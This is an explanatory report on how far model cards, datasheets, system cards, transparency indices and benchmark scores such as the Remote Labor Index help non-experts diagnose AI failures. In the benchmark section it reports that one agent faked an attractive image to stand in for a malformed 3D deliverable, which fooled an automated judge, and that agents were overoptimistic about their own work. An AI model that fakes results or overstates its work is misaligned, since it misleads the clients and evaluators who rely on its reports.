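# Whether model documentation and benchmarks let non-experts diagnose AI failures

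## Documentation, benchmarks and what it means to diagnose a failure

Model documentation is the written information that AI developers publish about their datasets, models and products. Developers also publish benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test tasks. One reason for publishing either is to let people outside the company judge where a system will work and where it will fail. Those people range from chatbot users deciding whether to trust an answer to hospital staff buying software that reads scans, and most of them have no training in machine learning. Researchers have only partly tested whether such readers can diagnose an AI system's failures from the published material. The answer depends on who is reading and on what counts as a diagnosis.

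### What developers publish, and for whom

A datasheet describes a dataset, the collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and spent about two years revising it with product teams and lawyers. The journal version contains seven groups of questions, which cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and upkeep. The questions include whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set, and whether it identifies sub-populations and in what proportions. A reader might guess from the answers that a model trained on the data will do badly for some people.

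"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) is mainly for dataset creators, who were supposed to think harder about their choices as they filled in the answers, and for people choosing datasets to build with. Policy makers, journalists and people affected by a model are secondary audiences. The paper also warns that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion document for the finished model. A model card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections, which cover the model's identity, its intended use, the factors that might change how well it works, the choice of metrics, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and any remaining warnings or advice. The main novelty was that developers would report separate scores, rather than a single one, for different groups of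 people, instruments (such as different cameras or microphones) and environments (such as poor light), and for combinations of these. The intended readers include software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and "impacted individuals" who might use the card to pursue remedies.

In practice, model cards have had a narrower audience. Google, where most of the proposal's authors worked, describes today's cards on its *Model Cards* page as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", though it adds that regulators and end users can still learn from them. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, also notes that the people who use model cards are often developers.

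The name "system card" covers two different kinds of document. Meta published a prototype of one kind in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that a model card is not enough on its own, because the same image classifier may flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. A system card therefore describes a product's components, how they interact and how they use people's data, following the outline in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues. Meta hoped that both "experts and nonexperts" would understand it, but conceded that adding or deleting one word could spoil a technical explanation. In June 2023 Meta released 22 of these cards for Facebook and Instagram.

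The other kind of system card, and what the term usually means now, is a long safety report on a leading general-purpose model. OpenAI appended one to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing model cards and earlier system cards as inspiration. It covered risks ranging from false statements to weapons and drew on more than 50 outside experts. Its stated aim was to motivate further work on safety measurement and mitigation, which concerns researchers more than customers. These reports have since grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas of testing in over 200 pages. Most of the tests are Anthropic's own, so most of the results are first-party, meaning that a developer reports them about its own model. OpenAI now also offers a shorter *Safety overview* (2026), which reduces the safety findings on GPT-6 Astra to seven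 points but still uses technical terms such as "Pareto improvement" and "steganographic CoT reasoning".

Benchmarks have the least to do with lay readers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric counts successes and failures on individual outputs and condenses them into one number. Benchmarks began as an aid to buyers, who in the 1960s ran standard programs on several computers to decide which to purchase. The modern form developed from the mid-1980s in speech recognition and machine translation, where research teams competed on public data and a referee scored their results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that AI companies also run benchmarks throughout development as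 a cheap and frequent signal of progress. Benchmarks are suited to deciding which model is better, but someone who wants to know where a particular model fails needs the individual successes and failures, or at least a breakdown of them.

### The four parts of diagnosis

A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong on a describable kind of input or in a describable situation. Suppose a housing office uses a tool that turns recorded phone calls into text. One garbled transcript is a failure, but it is a failure mode if the tool repeatedly gets sums of money wrong when callers speak with a particular accent.

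Someone at the office could diagnose the failure in any of four ways. The manager could predict it before buying the tool, after reading that the tool does worse on that accent. A clerk could notice it when a transcript gives a caller's rent as fifteen pounds and she remembers hearing fifty. Somebody could locate it by sorting the bad transcripts and finding that nearly all of them come from callers with that accent. And somebody could explain it, for example by establishing that the recordings used to train the tool included few speakers with that accent.

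A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The manager may have predicted the problem and still fail to notice it in a given transcript, since a wrong sum of money reads as smoothly as a right one. The clerk may notice ten errors and blame them on bad phone lines. Documentation also helps with some of the four parts more than others. A score for each accent helps with predicting and locating. No document can identify the one bad transcript in today's pile, though it can help the clerk choose which ones to check again. For explaining, a datasheet may suggest a possible cause, such as too few speakers of the accent, without showing that it is the actual cause, because mislabelled recordings or poor microphones could produce the same pattern. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) similarly argue in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that documentation can alert people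 to possible problems but does not necessarily give them an understanding of the causes.

The history behind model cards began when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then located the problem by measuring errors separately for each group. Gebru and colleagues cite figures showing that three commercial systems for classifying gender were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues complained that the people harmed by such errors had been the ones to discover them, after release. They wanted the group-by-group measurement to come first, so that a reader could predict the failure.

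### What an average can and cannot tell a reader

To see why the breakdown matters, suppose the developer tested the housing office's tool on 1,000 clips, 900 from speakers with accent A and 100 from speakers with accent B, and counted a clip as correct if the transcript contained no serious error.

| Clips | Number | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 900 | 864 | 36 | 96% |
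| Accent B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 924 | 76 | 92.4% |

If the developer publishes only the overall accuracy, the manager can expect about 76 errors in every 1,000 clips, provided her calls resemble the test clips. She can also compare the tool with a rival tested on the same clips, but she cannot tell whose calls the errors will affect. Even if she knew that 100 of the test clips were in accent B, the tool's accuracy on that accent could be anywhere from 24%, if all 76 errors fell among those clips, to 100%, if none did.

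The subgroup results, the separate scores for each accent, settle that. Errors are ten times as frequent in accent B, and a tenth of the clips account for more than half of the errors. The manager can also use the two accent scores to work out an average for her own callers, which the published average does not give her. If half of them have accent B, she should expect an accuracy of 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 60%, or 78%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks developers to explain this relation between overall and subgroup results, including how they weighted the groups.

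The average can lead an office to buy the wrong tool. Suppose a rival tool gets 91% right in both accents. Its published average is lower, at 91% to 92.4%, but it is the better choice for any office where more than about 14% of callers have accent B. For the half-and-half office, it is more accurate by 13 percentage points. The same problem exists on real leaderboards. A model at the top of a benchmark has done best on the majority of test examples, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) observes, but it may still do badly on the less frequent classes.

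Subgroup results are less certain when the group is small. If the tool transcribes 60 of 100 accent B clips correctly, its true accuracy for that accent could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. The chosen groups may also hide a difference that matters to the user. If 50 of the accent B clips came from good microphones and 50 from phone lines, the 60% could consist of 84% on the first and 36% on the second, and an office that only records phone calls would need the second figure. Model cards are supposed to reveal such differences by reporting results for combinations of factors, but they can do so only if the developer thought of the combination and had labelled clips for it. The manager also can't learn from any of these figures why the tool struggles.

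### From publication to diagnosis

Published material can help someone diagnose a failure only if six steps succeed in order. Somebody must test for the failure, and the developer must publish the result. The reader must then find it, understand it, see that it applies to their own case, and be in a position to act on it. If any step fails, the material doesn't help, although the reader may still discover the failure by other means, such as using the product. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed for only about 26% of failures.

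Testing already limits what a card can report in the original model card proposal. Mitchell and colleagues separate the factors that might matter from those the developer evaluated. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as possibly relevant. It gives results only for gender and age, because those were the labels available in the public celebrity photo dataset they used. A careful reader can at least see which of the listed factors were not tested. Nobody could list every relevant factor for a general-purpose model, so a record without failures is weak evidence that the model is reliable. A note to this effect was added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, cautioning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

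Developers decide how much of their testing to publish. Winecoff and Bogen stress that complete internal documentation does not guarantee that outsiders will see it, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its creator's honesty. Several audits have measured how fully developers fill in their public documents. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) criticizes model cards for including scores without a structured way to record how the developer obtained them or what assumptions their interpretation rests on.

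Finding a result is trivial in a two-page card but takes more effort in a long one. The introduction to Anthropic's system card of September 2026 includes the sentence "Output quality varies by language", but the section on multilingual performance begins nearly 190 pages later. A Welsh speaker who wants to know what the sentence means for her can use the contents list, if she is persistent enough. One participant in a study that Winecoff and Bogen review expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching.

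Readers also have to understand the documentation. The most useful warning in the smile detector's card is that the "false discovery rate" is much higher for older men, meaning that when the program reports that an older man is smiling, it is wrong more often than it is for other people. A reader who does not know the term will miss the warning. Some readers misunderstand even more basic information. In the same study of non-technical practitioners, a significant proportion could not correctly identify the basic purpose of the model whose documentation they were reading. Experiments have tried to find out which formats readers understand better.

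Recognising that a result applies to a particular case takes knowledge that the developer does not have. The housing manager knows how her callers speak, but she has to match that knowledge to a label such as "accent B", which someone else chose for another purpose. Matching is harder with general-purpose models, because a company that builds on somebody else's model may change the model's behaviour and usually cannot ask the original team what a line in the card means. The journal version of *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges the matching problem for datasets, whose creators cannot anticipate every use.

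Finally, a reader has to be able to act. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which practitioners who had documentation for a dataset raised ethical concerns unprompted more often than those who did not, but both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. Acting also takes authority as well as knowledge. A compliance officer cannot rewrite the code, and a tenant whose call the tool has garbled cannot choose a different tool.

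### How much evidence there was by 2024

Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation, analysed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings about documentation. They identified four ways, or "theories of change", by which documentation might improve how organisations govern AI. It could inform people who later deal with a system about its proper uses and risks. It could help teams with different expertise discuss those risks. It could prompt its writers and readers to reflect on ethical consequences. And it could improve development and governance generally, for instance by preserving knowledge when staff leave or giving auditors material to work from.

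Only the first of these routes requires an outside reader to diagnose anything. The others can work entirely inside the company. For example, a team filling in a model card may discover that its smile detector fails on older men and fix it before release. That is a good reason to write the card even if no customer reads it, but it does not show that a customer could have found the problem by reading it.

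The review describes the empirical evidence directly linking documentation to better governance outcomes as "limited", and its list of 37 frameworks supports that description. For 26 of them, including the original datasheet and model card proposals, the only evaluation was what the review calls a feasibility analysis, in which the framework's authors or another group filled in the form for a real or hypothetical dataset or model. Seven had a study with practitioners (the review's text gives the number as eight), and four had no evaluation. A feasibility analysis shows that a competent person can complete the document, but not whether reading it helps anyone predict, notice, locate or explain a failure.

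Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance rather than by a fixed search rule, so the review's counts describe their sample and not the whole field. They also focused mainly on documentation inside organisations, so most of the readers in their evidence are people who build, manage or oversee AI products for a living.

### Different readers, different evidence

"Non-expert" covers people in very different positions. Ordinary users of AI products have no training in machine learning or in assessing AI. Non-expert analysts, such as product managers or data-minded civil servants, work with models professionally but have no formal training in machine learning. Expert organisations, such as hospitals, regulators, auditors and safety institutes, have professional skill in assessing systems or their effects, but may not have expertise in how models work inside.

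Each of them would have different evidence about the housing office's tool. The tenant knows what he said on the phone, so he would be the best person to spot an error in the transcript if he ever saw it. But he sees only one call, so he can't tell that other people with his accent have the same trouble. An analyst at the office may have ten thousand transcripts and can find a pattern no tenant could see, but she needs the recordings or the tenants' complaints to know which transcripts are wrong. A regulator can demand the subgroup results from the developer or commission a test with a thousand new recordings.

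Professional knowledge also changes what people look for in a document. Winecoff and Bogen report that when one group of researchers developed a documentation framework for healthcare data, the machine learning experts cared most about the composition of the dataset, while the healthcare experts focused on the diagnoses and how the data was collected. Hospital staff might thus spot a failure mode that an engineer would overlook, but struggle with an accuracy metric that the engineer understands easily. We can therefore infer little about the tenant, who will probably never see a model card, from an experiment in which analysts learn to use subgroup results. Nor would the tenant's failure to read a model card show that a regulator couldn't understand it.

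## What published model and dataset documents contain

Several research teams have counted what published documents contain. Most of the documents they examined come from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model for others to download. The site calls the text on each model's main page a "model card" and does not check it before publication. Most cards there describe how the developer trained the model but include no limitations or test results, although the cards of popular models contain more.

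### What 32,111 model cards contained in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined a snapshot of Hugging Face from 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models on the site, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

There were too many cards to read by hand, so the team wrote a program to sort the text into sections. It removed tables, computer code, links and images, then searched the headings and remaining text for keywords. For instance, it classified text that mentioned CO2 as a section on environmental impact. About 90% of the sections matched one of the program's categories.

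| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

An evaluation section may describe the test data without giving a score. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections presented results, or about 4% of all cards. The true share was probably higher, because the program had already removed the tables, where scores are likely to appear. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 42% of cards gave results in their text. The results were mostly averages over a whole test set rather than for subgroups.

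The limitations sections varied in usefulness. Some included a warning that a summarising model processes only the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a reader can predict that its summary of a long contract will leave out the end. Others contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but do not identify any failure. Disclaimers appeared in 89% of the limitations sections for the top 100 models. The share of new cards that discussed limitations at all also fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after the team allowed for changes in the kinds of model on the site.

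### Whether practice has improved since

The number of model cards on Hugging Face has grown much faster than the number that describe risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. But 52,983 of those still had the default template, which asks the developer to describe the risks, and others only referred the reader to another card. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, that described any risk. In October 2022, at least 4,179 cards (13%) had done so. Over those 21 months, the number of cards describing a risk more than doubled, while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

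The unedited templates can also inflate keyword counts like the one from 2022, since an empty section headed "Limitations" can match the search. Such counts are therefore more reliable for showing that information is missing than that it is present.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is a more recent study of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a program that converts a model's page into a standardised list of the model's components and properties. The program found stated limitations for 16.7% of the models, a safety risk assessment for 9.8%, and dataset names for 39%. These percentages could be too low, because the program may have missed warnings that developers wrote as ordinary prose.

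For *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues (2025) read 90 popular model cards from four websites in April 2025. Training data appeared in 39 cards, limitations in 38, evaluation in 36 and risks in 34, but only four cards explained what the developer had done about the risks. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted cards to list factors such as skin type and lighting, but Mehraj and colleagues found only hardware and software listed as factors. A buyer could learn from those entries which graphics processor a model needs, but not whether it works less well in poor light.

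*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% included the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Many mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but few described them in depth.

In the latest check, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, had separate sections on several of these subjects. The two-thirds share does not establish an improvement over 2022, when 39% of top cards discussed limitations, or 2025, when 42% did, because the 2026 check also counted statements of intended use and 18 cards are too few to show a trend.

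### What a small business could predict from a card

Some warnings are too general to be informative. The risks that Rao and colleagues collected included "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which would apply to any model. Others were specific enough to use, such as trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens".

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) examined 132 documents by hand for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* and found the same range. They turned the original model card proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions, each about one kind of information, and found that 18 kinds were each missing from more than half of the documents. Only 32% covered situations in which people should not use the model. Two of the cards they discuss, one detailed and one vague, show how much the wording matters to a small business.

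Suppose a shop owner wants to count customers with a camera above the door and is considering PeopleNet, a model from the chip company Nvidia that finds people, bags and faces in pictures. Its model card specifies colour images of 960 by 544 pixels as input. The card also lists conditions in which the model may do badly, including dark lighting, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and objects more than 20% hidden or cut off.

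| Possible failure in the shop | Could the owner predict it from these conditions? |
|---|---|
| The count drops on winter evenings | Yes, if the doorway is dark |
| The model misses people in a crowd | Yes, where others hide more than a fifth of them |
| The model misses faces far from the camera | Yes, once she has worked out how large they appear |
| The count is out by 30% on an ordinary day | No, because the conditions come without error rates |
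| The model misses wheelchair users more often than other people | No, because the conditions concern the picture and not who is in it |
| The model counts a mannequin as a customer | No, because the conditions concern objects that are hard to see |

The third prediction concerns faces that shrink to 10 pixels, which happens to a face about 20 centimetres high when the picture's 544-pixel height covers about 11 metres. Few shop cameras have such a wide view, so the owner can probably ignore that warning indoors but not in a car park. The conditions would also help her locate a failure later. If the count seemed low, she could compare evenings with afternoons before looking for another cause.

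Suppose a non-expert wants to sort reviews from her Dutch customers. Bhat and colleagues describe a language model on Hugging Face, with more than 5,000 downloads a month, that is identified on its card as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used type of language model). She could predict from this that the model would have trouble with French reviews, but not whether it would cope with slang. The card does not indicate whether the developers had news articles, social media posts or customer reviews in mind, or whether the model suits spoken as well as written language.

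Of the 132 documents, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. A machine learning engineer may find what she needs in these papers, but a shop owner probably won't.

### What the largest developers disclose

Hugging Face includes the work of students and hobbyists, so its averages are a poor guide to the companies behind the best-known AI products. Since 2023 a group of researchers, mainly at US universities, has scored those companies separately. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), lists 100 kinds of information about a company's main model and gives 13 companies one point for each kind they had disclosed as of May 2025. Of the 100, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and the company's policies.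 Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then correct or add to its entry, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the mean company score was 41 out of 100, with a range from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The mean was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Some companies did disclose less in 2025. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

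Companies also earn points for disclosing their water consumption or organisation chart, so a high total does not mean that a customer can predict failures. The most relevant indicators are those on risks, which in this edition also cover limitations. Companies earned 32% of the available points for risks, compared with 40% for capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities when they released it, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of its risks. Nine listed the risks they had considered, so a customer is more likely to learn which problems a company considered than how often they occurred.

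Companies disclosed even less about training data. They earned 15% of the points for disclosing its basic properties, and eight of the 13 earned none. Five disclosed how much data they used. The scores imply that at most two disclosed the mix of languages in the data. A Dutch or Welsh speaker could have learned from that mix that the model was trained on little text in their language.

Companies that let people download their models are not necessarily more open about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. None of these audits examined datasheets, so they measure how much developers tell a model's users about its data, not how well datasheets describe datasets.

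### Whether a detailed card attracts users

Developers might write better cards if doing so brought them more users. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards do attract users by adding detailed ones to 42 models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. All the models were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. One member of the team, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, wrote the cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

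The team added 26 cards in one week and 16 in the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. Downloads might have changed anyway, so the team also tracked 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = change for models with new cards − change for comparison models

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

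Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and a holiday should have affected the comparison models as well. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from only 16 models, and the team itself calls for larger trials.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that more people understood the model's limitations. They might have downloaded it because the new card included instructions or looked professional. A good warning could also reduce downloads. If the shop owner learned from a card that a model fails in dark doorways and chose another one, the card would have helped her avoid a failure, but her choice would have counted as a lost download in this experiment. To measure understanding, researchers would have to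 ask readers what they expect a model to get wrong and compare their answers with its actual errors.

### Why the documents are thin

Companies have commercial reasons to publish some facts and withhold others. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help sell a model, while describing its risks could invite lawsuits from customers the model harms. Copyright cases give companies a similar reason to withhold information about training data. But these pressures do not fully explain what companies withhold, and they leave some freedom to choose how much to disclose. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

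Smaller developers may leave out information because they run out of time, not because they want to conceal it. Bhat and colleagues argue that teams sacrifice good documentation for concerns that seem more pressing, such as reaching the market quickly. The most useful parts of a card are also the hardest to write. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, a survey of eight people including engineers, a lawyer and a policy manager, respondents found the sections on uses and on risks and limitations the most difficult to write. They also ranked bias, risks and limitations second among the sections they would read first.

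Of the 64,116 risk sections that Rao and colleagues found, 96% were exact duplicates of others. The team suspects that many developers adapt an existing model and keep its text. The copied warnings may still be true, but adapting a model can change how it fails. For example, retraining the Dutch language model on legal documents might make it better at contracts and worse at customer reviews, and the old card would not mention either change.

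The same thing can happen when a developer updates its own model. Bhat and colleagues warn that a model's documentation may no longer match its behaviour after repeated improvements, and cite interviews with 45 practitioners who named outdated documents as a major concern. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. Their customers may therefore struggle to tell whether a warning applies to the version they are using.

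### What automated drafting can and cannot add

Software could write much of a model card. In the 2022 audit, 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections came from tools that train a model and write part of its card. Hugging Face has built a tool that suggests standard text on risks and limitations for each type of model, so that people who have never written a card can start one. Language models can draft a whole card from a model's files and research paper.

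A model card drafted by a language model depends on what the developer has already recorded. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested this by withholding one source of information at a time. Without the research paper, the language model left considerably more sections empty. This is a serious limitation because many popular models have no paper, as Liang and colleagues note.

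The emissions tools work because they can measure a model's energy use during training. A program that only reads files has no similar way to detect that a model misses people in wheelchairs. It could flag the problem as possible based on the cards of similar models, which might prompt a developer to investigate, but someone would still have to collect pictures of wheelchair users and count the errors. Forty minutes may be enough for a developer to write up what they already know, but it is rarely enough to do this testing.

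Automated text could also make incomplete testing harder to spot. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing, when it measures only how much they have reported. Three fluent paragraphs about models in general might persuade the shop owner that someone has already checked this one, when an empty limitations section would have shown her that she needs to ask.

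## What benchmark reports reveal and omit

When developers publish test results, they mostly report benchmark scores averaged over a whole test. To produce such a score, someone has to choose the tasks and settings, write the instructions, decide what counts as a success and average the outcomes. Each step can hide failures from a reader who sees only the final number.

A recent score illustrates all five steps. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a new model on 9 November. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

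### How a score is made

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through a long task by themselves. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from samples of past work they bought from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). It contains 240 projects, each with a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

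A benchmark can reveal failures only on the kinds of tasks it includes. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result, and some that are hard to judge on a web page, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see. A tutor or project manager can therefore learn almost nothing from the score about how the model would fail at their work.

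The instructions can prevent failures that would occur in ordinary use. Each agent receives the brief and a prompt listing the file formats that the judges' software can open. A client who did not think to mention formats might get unusable files more often than the judges did.

The settings include the software around the model and the time and money it may spend. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked by typing commands, but 0.8% when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later, more generous setup in which agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. Fable 5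 completed 15.8% of the projects in this setup. Someone who types the same brief into a chat window would probably see more failures.

Anthropic's page gives one setting for the 41.3% score, "High effort", and refers readers to the model's system card for the method. According to a note, scores use each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise, so Fable 5.2 apparently had a higher setting that this test did not use.

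The scoring rule determines what counts as a failure. On the index, three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. An empty file and a floor plan with one wrong wall can both count as failures. The judges write down their reasons, but the score doesn't include them.

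Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the agents failed almost every project, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to the reliability of a score of 41.3%.

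Automated judges are cheaper, but they can miss failures. The Center for AI Safety built one from a leading model and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of older agents. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose between them, but it would give them a badly misleading idea of how often the models fail.

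Refusals raise another scoring problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 declined to answer some test questions because of its safeguards. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another model, Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions in its place, but significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A customer who reads only the ranking can't tell which model produced the successful answers.

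The final score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, and the number of tasks can change. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Fable 5's first score on the index as 16.1%, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing. If the model had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center's later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240.

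### What a reader can learn from 41.3%

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on 240 projects means 99 successes and 141 failures. According to the index's documentation, scores are based on a private set of 230 projects, but other scores in Anthropic's table, such as 17.9% and 20.8%, correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240 but not out of 230. With either total, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional's standard on most projects.

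The score is also less precise than its decimal place suggests. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 47%. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, gives no such range, so a reader might think Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, is better at freelance work than GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%, although they differ by only one project.

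Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know more than how often it fails. The table shows how fully the benchmark's publications and Anthropic's product page answer the obvious questions.

| Question about Fable 5.2 | Closest published answer | Which system it describes |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | On 58.7% of projects | Fable 5.2 |
| On which kinds of project? | A few examples, without success rates by category | Fable 5 and earlier agents |
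| What goes wrong? | Percentages for four types of problem | Six agents from 2025 |
| Why? | Researchers' suggestions | Fable 5 and earlier agents |

The percentages in the third row come from about 400 judgements of agents that completed at most 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the judges' written reasons and found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example because a house changed its appearance between two views. Some deliverables had several of these problems. In July 2026 Scale AI still listed these percentages on the same leaderboard page as the score of the much stronger Fable 5, so a reader could easily assume that they described current models.

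The Center for AI Safety's examples are more recent. One project is an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover. The owner of a similar company who is considering Fable 5.2 for such a job could learn that the newer models' animations were smoother and better synchronised with the sound, but that a client would still not have accepted Fable 5's version. She would not find out whether Fable 5.2 has improved enough, or how many of the other animation projects it completed.

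The length of a job is a poor predictor of failure here, so she could not assume that the model would do better with smaller jobs. The Center grouped projects by how long they took a professional and found that the success rate did not fall as the jobs got longer. Agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

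Mazeika and colleagues suggest that one reason agents failed is that many could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The Center also found agents too optimistic about their work. Its critic agent improved the results, which supports this explanation, but the Center does not report scores with and without the critic, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem it solved.

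Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps. Only ten of the index's projects are public, and the rest are private so that developers cannot train models on them. Keeping them private makes the score more trustworthy, but it also prevents the owner of the tree-care company from looking through the failures for jobs like hers.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A benchmark's name can also mislead readers about what it measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It found weaknesses in how the benchmarks' creators defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

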